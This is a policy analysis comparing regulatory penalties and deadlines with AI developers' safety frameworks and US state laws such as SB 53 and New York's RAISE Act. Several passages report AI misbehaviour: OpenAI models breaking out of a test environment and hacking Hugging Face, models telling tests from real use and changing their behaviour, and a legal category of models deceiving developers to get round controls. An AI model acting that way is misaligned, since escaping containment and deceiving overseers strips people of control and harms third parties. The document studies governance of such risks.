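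Both estimates of the value of targeting are based on calculations about hypothetical inspections. They agree despite very different settings, which makes it more credible that targeting is valuable. Discretion carries the risk that an official may spare a firm for bad reasons. That risk did not outweigh the benefits of discretion in Gujarat, but it might where officials are less motivated or more corrupt.

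### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can also increase the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They recorded the number of late parents for four weeks. Some of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late.

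More parents came late after the fine began. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, lateness did not return to its earlier level. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned this into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini instead emphasise what parents learned from the fine. Parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and they learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was not very bad. They could not unlearn this, which would explain why they kept coming late after the fine ended.

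Gneezy and Rustichini's famous day-care experiment involved only ten centres. They had only weekly averages for each centre, as they acknowledged when they designed *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Those averages cannot show whether many parents started coming late occasionally or a few stopped trying to come on time.

The daycare study is also a poor guide to companies in most respects. A parent sees the teacher every day and may feel ashamed, while a company's managers may never meet the people at risk. The fine did not increase for parents who were late repeatedly, and a centre that wanted punctual parents could have charged far more. The paper mills responded to fines in the opposite way from the parents. Their managers were deciding on behalf of a company, and a fine was a sign that the regulator might impose more.

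The danger of a low fixed penalty does still apply when firms had previously taken the duty seriously. If managers fear an unknown punishment for missing a deadline, a published fine of a few thousand dollars could reassure them. A daily penalty or a higher charge for repeat violations would make this less likely, because firms could not treat a single payment as the full price of ignoring the rule.

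### Conditions for penalties to work

Inspection is the best-supported condition for penalties to improve safety. Randomly assigned inspections in California and in OSHA's federal programme reduced injuries, and both programmes sent inspectors to workplaces where they were likely to find problems. In Gujarat, extra visits without that selection achieved little.

Several studies also suggest that inspections need a consequence to be effective. US factories, Pennsylvania manufacturers and paper mills all improved after penalties but showed no detectable improvement after milder responses. None of these comparisons was randomized, and the evidence on workplace orders suggests that a binding order to repair a hazard may be enough without a penalty.

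Two studies using quite different methods support making penalties visible to other firms. Only Johnson's work supports the idea that publicity needs strong unions to be effective. The finding that a fine's existence matters more than its size comes mostly from Shimshack and Ward's work. The estimate of large benefits from escalating penalties comes from one model of US air pollution, although Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment also supports escalation. The evidence that a small fine can backfire comes from one field experiment with parents.

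Deadlines have been studied least. These researchers counted injuries, violations and emissions, but none tested whether a firm fixes a hazard sooner when it has 30 days instead of 90, or when the penalty grows each day after the deadline. CISA's figures on software repairs come closer to such a test, but the federal agencies that had to meet its deadlines faced no fines.

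## AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks and what they promise

Like regulation, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define hazards in advance, as dangerous abilities a model might have, and tie each to a response. But each company writes its own framework and decides whether a model has reached a danger level and how long the response may take.

### Anthropic's policy

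Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover AI that can help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage them. The fourth covers AI that can do the work of large research teams or dramatically speed it up.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the precautions it plans to take and tougher ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to show that neither hackers backed by a powerful state nor a malicious chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical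 development work, and systematically test how its models behave. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could complete all of them without showing that its models were secure.

Anthropic promises to delay a model only if it is past the research threshold and one of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until it can match them. If several companies are close together and one is careless, Anthropic does not promise to wait, although it says it would strongly consider a pause. That situation is quite likely, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according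 to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*.

The policy's firm deadlines are for publishing information. Anthropic must issue a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. A separate roadmap sets target dates for safety work, and Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. One goal was to build a system by 1 January 2027 that could find ways around Anthropic's weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, but the company itself judged whether it had met the goal.

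Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy make the final decision on each risk report. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must also approve. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic can publish the new text as late as the day it takes effect.

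### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

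OpenAI therefore attaches a condition to its models instead of a deadline. In principle this protects people better than an abatement date, because nobody uses the model until the safeguards are ready. It works like a stop order that the company issues to itself and can also lift. However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

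Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, Google tightens security. Before that model's general release, Google also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added lower levels that it will track, and raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both sets of levels and includes tests by outside organisations.

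A workplace abatement order differs from all three frameworks.

| | OSHA abatement order | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | An inspector finds a violation | Anthropic decides that it has crossed a threshold | OpenAI decides that a model is High or Critical | Google decides that a model has reached a critical level |
| Required action | The employer fixes the hazard | Anthropic's planned precautions, with a delay in two situations | Sufficient safeguards before release or, at Critical, during development | Tighter security and a safety case before general release |
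| Date | Set in the citation | For reports only | None | None |
| Who checks | OSHA can inspect again | Executives, and sometimes the board, the trust and outside reviewers | An advisory group, leaders and a board committee | Google, with some outside testing |
| Who can change the terms | OSHA or the review commission | Anthropic's board | OpenAI | Google |

An employer that misses its deadline for fixing a known hazard can owe $16,550 a day. AI developers' safety frameworks contain no penalties, although some laws now penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI describe how they comply with such laws in separate documents, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so parts of their main frameworks may remain voluntary.

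### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

A carmaker has to report a defect it should have known about, even if it never concluded that the defect existed, and the regulator can make its own finding. Under the AI frameworks, nothing happens until the company itself makes the finding. A lot can depend on that finding, as with Anthropic's research threshold.

Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also cross it if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate is a demanding test because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times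 the computing power. A year at double the rate would have to bring the equivalent of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, the evaluation group, then examined the company's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed staff. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish that from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

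On 8 July, a week before that date, Anthropic revised the threshold so that it no longer covered a steady or slowing rate of progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The reason it gave is sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. But a regulated firm would normally need someone else's approval to redefine a hazard that it might be about to create.

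On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The duty to inform investors may have done more than the safety policy to make the finding public. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and its policy sets no date for completing the precautions it plans at this level.

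Outsiders can't easily check the decision either. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the data could also keep it confidential and act on what it found.

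### Promises the companies have changed

Anthropic promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It also acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

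The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises people had relied on in important decisions. This is a serious harm, since employees may have joined Anthropic because of the promise and legislators may have thought a law less urgent. Congress similarly postponed the deadline for automatic train control, but it had to pass a law to do so, and it gave the railways a new date.

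A smaller change from 2024 is even closer to a missed abatement date. Anthropic (2026) lists several occasions on which it did not follow the exact terms of its first policy. It had promised to test its models every three months and finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months. An employer that missed an abatement date by three days could not double the time allowed on its own authority. Anthropic did disclose the lapse itself, and it explained that the extra days had improved the tests. Three months may have been too short, and a regulator could have reached the same conclusion, but it would have heard from someone besides the company first.

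OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed danger levels set out in the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. Much of the text dated from 2023, so it probably needed revision. OpenAI said it was making its safeguards stricter, but nothing in the framework would have stopped it from weakening them.

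### The record since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have models tested inside and outside the company before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies that eventually signed, based on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50% overall, but only 17% for protecting weights. The scores measure openness better than safety, because a company that protected its weights without describing how could still score badly.

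The White House commitments had no deadlines, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, so the deadline seems to have had some effect, even without a penalty. Some other signatories published nothing in time.

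Elon Musk's company xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date in May 2025, and published the document in August. It owed no penalty for the delay. A promise to publish a document is also about the easiest kind to keep, because writing one requires no scientific breakthrough.

The companies' conduct in 2026 is better evidence for the frameworks. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Although it had not made a final decision, it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its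 largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said that work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public on 30 September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic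 postponed training its next model until January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

A six-week delay is a serious commercial sacrifice when rivals are only a few months behind, so these decisions were more than public relations. It's less clear how far the frameworks caused them. OpenAI tightened its rules after one of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay, but its policy did not clearly require the delay either. The companies were also facing lawsuits and calls for new laws. Companies can still choose not to slow down, and there is no recorded case yet in which a framework forced a company to stop against its leaders' wishes.

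Governments have mostly responded with further voluntary agreements. On 29 September six executives, including those of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Its auditors could be valuable because the board committee is supposed to make sure the problems they find get fixed, but the committee has no deadline for doing so. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten companies and six countries signed on 9 November, has no deadlines either, as The Next Web reported.

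### Voluntary programmes in other industries

Chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members in the United States agreed to follow codes on safety and pollution, but their trade association did not punish those that broke them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical firms. Members did not improve faster, and on some measures they improved more slowly. Firms with worse pollution were also more likely to join, perhaps because they needed the good reputation more. The study did not measure accidents, so it can't show whether members became safer in other ways.

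*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which US facilities kept their commitments to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to follow through. Facilities that had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to, as were those with poor compliance records. A general expectation of inspection seems to make companies take self-regulation more seriously, while a specific threat may lead them to make promises meant to end the threat. AI developers have made most of their promises with little inspection.

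Carmakers provide the best evidence for voluntary promises. In March 2016, twenty companies that made nearly all the cars sold in the United States agreed to fit automatic emergency braking to almost all new light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA estimated that this would happen three years sooner than under a formal rule. Some companies were late, but all twenty had met the commitment by the end of 2023.

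The braking pledge had advantages that most AI promises lack. The technology already existed, the companies had agreed on a test, and the pledge had a deadline. NHTSA and an insurers' research group also published each company's progress every year. The pledge got a basic system into cars quickly, but the carmakers had agreed to a fairly easy test at low speeds. NHTSA thought getting a good system would take a legal requirement, and in 2024 it issued a rule requiring new cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

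### Which AI hazards are ready for deadlines

A binding deadline can be enforced only if someone can tell whether a firm has met it, which is very hard for some AI hazards. The International AI Safety Report (2026) warned that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour in response. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a margin, so that they would give warning well before a model reached a danger level. The company later dropped the fixed margin because it could not measure it with confidence. In February 2026 it said that ruling out one of its research thresholds for a new model required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a legislature had written one of these tests into law, companies might now be working to pass a test that no longer measured the danger.

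AI also changes faster than regulators can usually revise their rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas the Federal Railroad Administration spent more than four years revising which lines needed train control. Some AI hazards also have no known fix. Researchers can reduce the chance that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, but they cannot rule it out, and a deadline would not give them a way to do so. The limits on car exhaust in the 1970s eventually worked because engineers already had a promising device and a reliable way to test it.

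These are good reasons not to set a date for solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend, but much weaker reasons to avoid deadlines altogether, because many AI hazards are more ordinary. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems in 2026. Federal agencies already have three days to fix the worst software flaws, and an AI developer with a large engineering staff and its own AI models should be able to meet similar deadlines. An inspector could also check whether a company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, as OpenAI now does, or whether it keeps records of what its models do.

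Deadlines are even easier to set for reporting. Anthropic already gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model, so it evidently thinks a developer can meet such a limit. But its experience with three-month testing suggests that staff who rush a test may miss the ability they are looking for. A regulator should probably allow more time for difficult tests than for reporting a result the company already has.

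Anthropic's argument about competitors supports binding rules. If a developer cannot pause alone because its rivals would carry on, a rule that stops all of them removes the problem. Anthropic accepts this, and its policy describes third-party oversight of all the leading developers as the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or release of a model that fails safety requirements. However, a national law could not bind developers abroad, and Amodei puts Chinese models only six to twelve months behind American ones. A rule that caused long delays would therefore need either international agreement or a willingness to give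 up some of that lead.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body within the US government that would evaluate the most advanced models. According to thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the proposal had no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous. Soares is right that evaluation alone is not enough. A regulator that can identify a hazard but cannot order anyone to deal with it is in much the same position as the accident investigators who recommended automatic train control for nearly four decades.

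For hazards without a known fix, a law could require a pause of fixed length, or forbid further use of a model until the company has shown that it is safe enough. Amodei's proposal includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve its successors, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks as Dario Amodei*. Such a period is easy to check, and a regulator can enforce it without knowing how to solve alignment. But the period can end before anyone has found the problem, so it would work best with a power to extend it. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts 14 days. It will also decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start training its next model.

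## State laws that penalise AI developers for breaking their own frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that begin to apply in 2027. Developers still decide what to promise in their frameworks, but the laws let these states penalise them for breaking those promises.

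SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 follows the report they published in June 2025. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the near-final text for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the approach "very light-touch".

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. These thresholds are easy to apply but imprecise. A company that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations could stay under the computing limit, and a start-up with billions in funding but little revenue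 would avoid most of the duties.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger has to come from a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must describe the company's danger thresholds and safeguards, which the company chooses itself.

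With each new model, a large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments. For models it uses internally, it sends a confidential summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Apart from whistleblowers' reports, the confidential summaries are the state's main way to learn of a hazard in an unreleased model.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. An incident is critical if

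- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Legislators narrowed this list so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, which leaves out many near misses. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, news reports mentioned no injuries. OpenAI therefore probably had to report the attack under SB 53 only if the models had deceived the company in the way the law describes. By contrast, makers of consumer products must report a dangerous defect even if it has not hurt anyone.

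A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, so a developer that expects to break a promise can remove the promise first.

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it doesn't publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the money. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section sets no penalty for them.

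SB 53 sets deadlines for documents and reports, but not for fixing hazards. A developer that finds a model has crossed a danger threshold has to put safeguards in place by a certain date only if its own framework sets one, and the main frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not. The law also gives developers a reason not to add such dates, because a company that missed its own 60-day deadline for a safeguard could owe a penalty it would have avoided by setting no deadline.

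### What a $1 million maximum can deter

An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million, and legislators cut it to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. For the smallest company that can owe the penalty, the new maximum is

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue,

or what it takes in every 18 hours. The original maximum would have been 2%, or about a week's revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour.

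Suppose a developer would lose $10 million in profit by delaying a release two weeks to finish a safeguard it promised in its framework. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, it would be $9 million better off releasing on schedule without the safeguard.

The attorney general might be able to count more than one violation, because it is unclear from SB 53's penalty section whether a release without three promised safeguards is one violation or three, or whether each day counts separately. OSHA sometimes penalises each unguarded machine separately, which can multiply the total penalty. No court has yet decided how to count violations under SB 53.

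A developer could also face consequences beyond the payment, because a court ruling that it had broken its safety promises would interest its customers, its investors and people suing it over an accident. Even small fines seemed to deter the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, but those mills could see that their regulator actually imposed them.

Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. This may have weakened the law more than the smaller penalty did, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has followed its internal procedures.

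### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

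According to Nolan, the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the safeguards are necessary when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

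OpenAI had also concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not think the framework was ambiguous.

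OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always meant, but the company clarified the wording only when it released a model for which the difference mattered. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge could apply the same reasoning here. But courts are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, and SB 53 does not settle which principle should apply. It excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but its penalty section has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework.

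OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release, adding a few words about autonomy and publishing them with a justification within 30 days. It would then clearly have complied, even though the model would have been just as dangerous and had the same safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point when he said SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed.

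The law still did some good in this case. Before 2026 OpenAI could have ignored the complaint, but now it had a legal reason to explain its decision, and the explanation revealed that it could not measure autonomy directly. However, the case also showed other developers that precise promises are risky. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI because the company's framework tied particular safeguards to a particular danger level, and a vaguer framework would have given the group less to check. The law may therefore lead companies to write less specific frameworks, or to keep detailed commitments out of the document they publish for legal purposes.

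The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating, and it does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 since then. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but it relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), so it may still bring a case under SB 53.

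### New York drops its release ban

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much stronger before it was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

According to a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed the requirement for an annual outside audit and the ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the original law defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

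The release ban was the most important loss because it did not depend on the developer's framework. Like the general duty clause in US workplace law, it would have held a company responsible for a danger even if the company had never promised to address it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her concern is reasonable, because OSHA can point to hazards an industry already recognises, while AI developers still disagree about how to test for many risks. But legislators could have asked a regulator to define an unreasonable risk instead of deleting the ban.

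New York's amended law is stricter than California's in some ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has happened. In California the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer can more easily argue that its staff were still investigating. New York's rule makes it harder for a company to delay a report as GM did with its ignition switch, but it does not cover a developer that avoids learning the facts.

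New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which the developers will pay for. A large developer can't build, release or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns it and whom officials should contact. The office can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, the only daily penalty in the law. The attorney general has to seek the larger penalties.

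The office's power to write rules may matter more in the long run. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office may add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. It could perhaps ask a developer to give a date for fixing the cause of an incident. The developer would still choose that date, but officials could check whether it was met.

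### Illinois adds annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's version, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The law allows penalties of up to $3 million per violation, including the first, and only the state attorney general can seek them.

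Most of the Illinois law does not apply yet. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file ownership statements and must not make false claims about catastrophic risk. The duties to publish a framework, report incidents and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028, according to a timetable in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
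|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
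| Deadline for fixing a hazard | None | None | None |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The auditor will check whether each developer has followed its framework, and the developer must publish a redacted report and share the audit with the attorney general, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

Audits could increase the expected penalty more than the higher maximum does. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a broken promise, an audit raises this to 60%, and discovery always leads to the maximum penalty. With a $3 million maximum, the audit would raise the expected penalty from $300,000 to $1.8 million. Tripling California's $1 million maximum without an audit would raise it only from $100,000 to $300,000.

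TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this objection, since an auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. But the auditor could at least have seen the test results, and someone other than OpenAI would have made the judgement. A more serious limitation is that the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass every year.

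### Federal attempts to override the states

Legislators in Illinois estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, enough to create a national standard in practice, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). President Trump's administration prefers a single, lighter federal standard. Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), but Congress has not passed a law that does so for AI safety. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

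The administration has tried other ways to block state AI laws. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The order also withheld some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. By the end of November no court had ruled on the task force's challenges or the commission's theory, and the three states' laws remained in place.

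Political pressure worked better against a bill that had not yet passed. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate opposing a bill much like SB 53 and calling the Utah bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee unopposed but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

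The main argument for pre-emption is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, said conflicting requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker for these three laws than for other AI laws. New York copied many of California's definitions almost word for word, the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet the usual deadline in all three states. The rules could still diverge later, especially if New York's new office uses its powers.

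In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its ban on state laws was broad enough to make the bill harmful overall. Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

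### A federal bill with daily penalties

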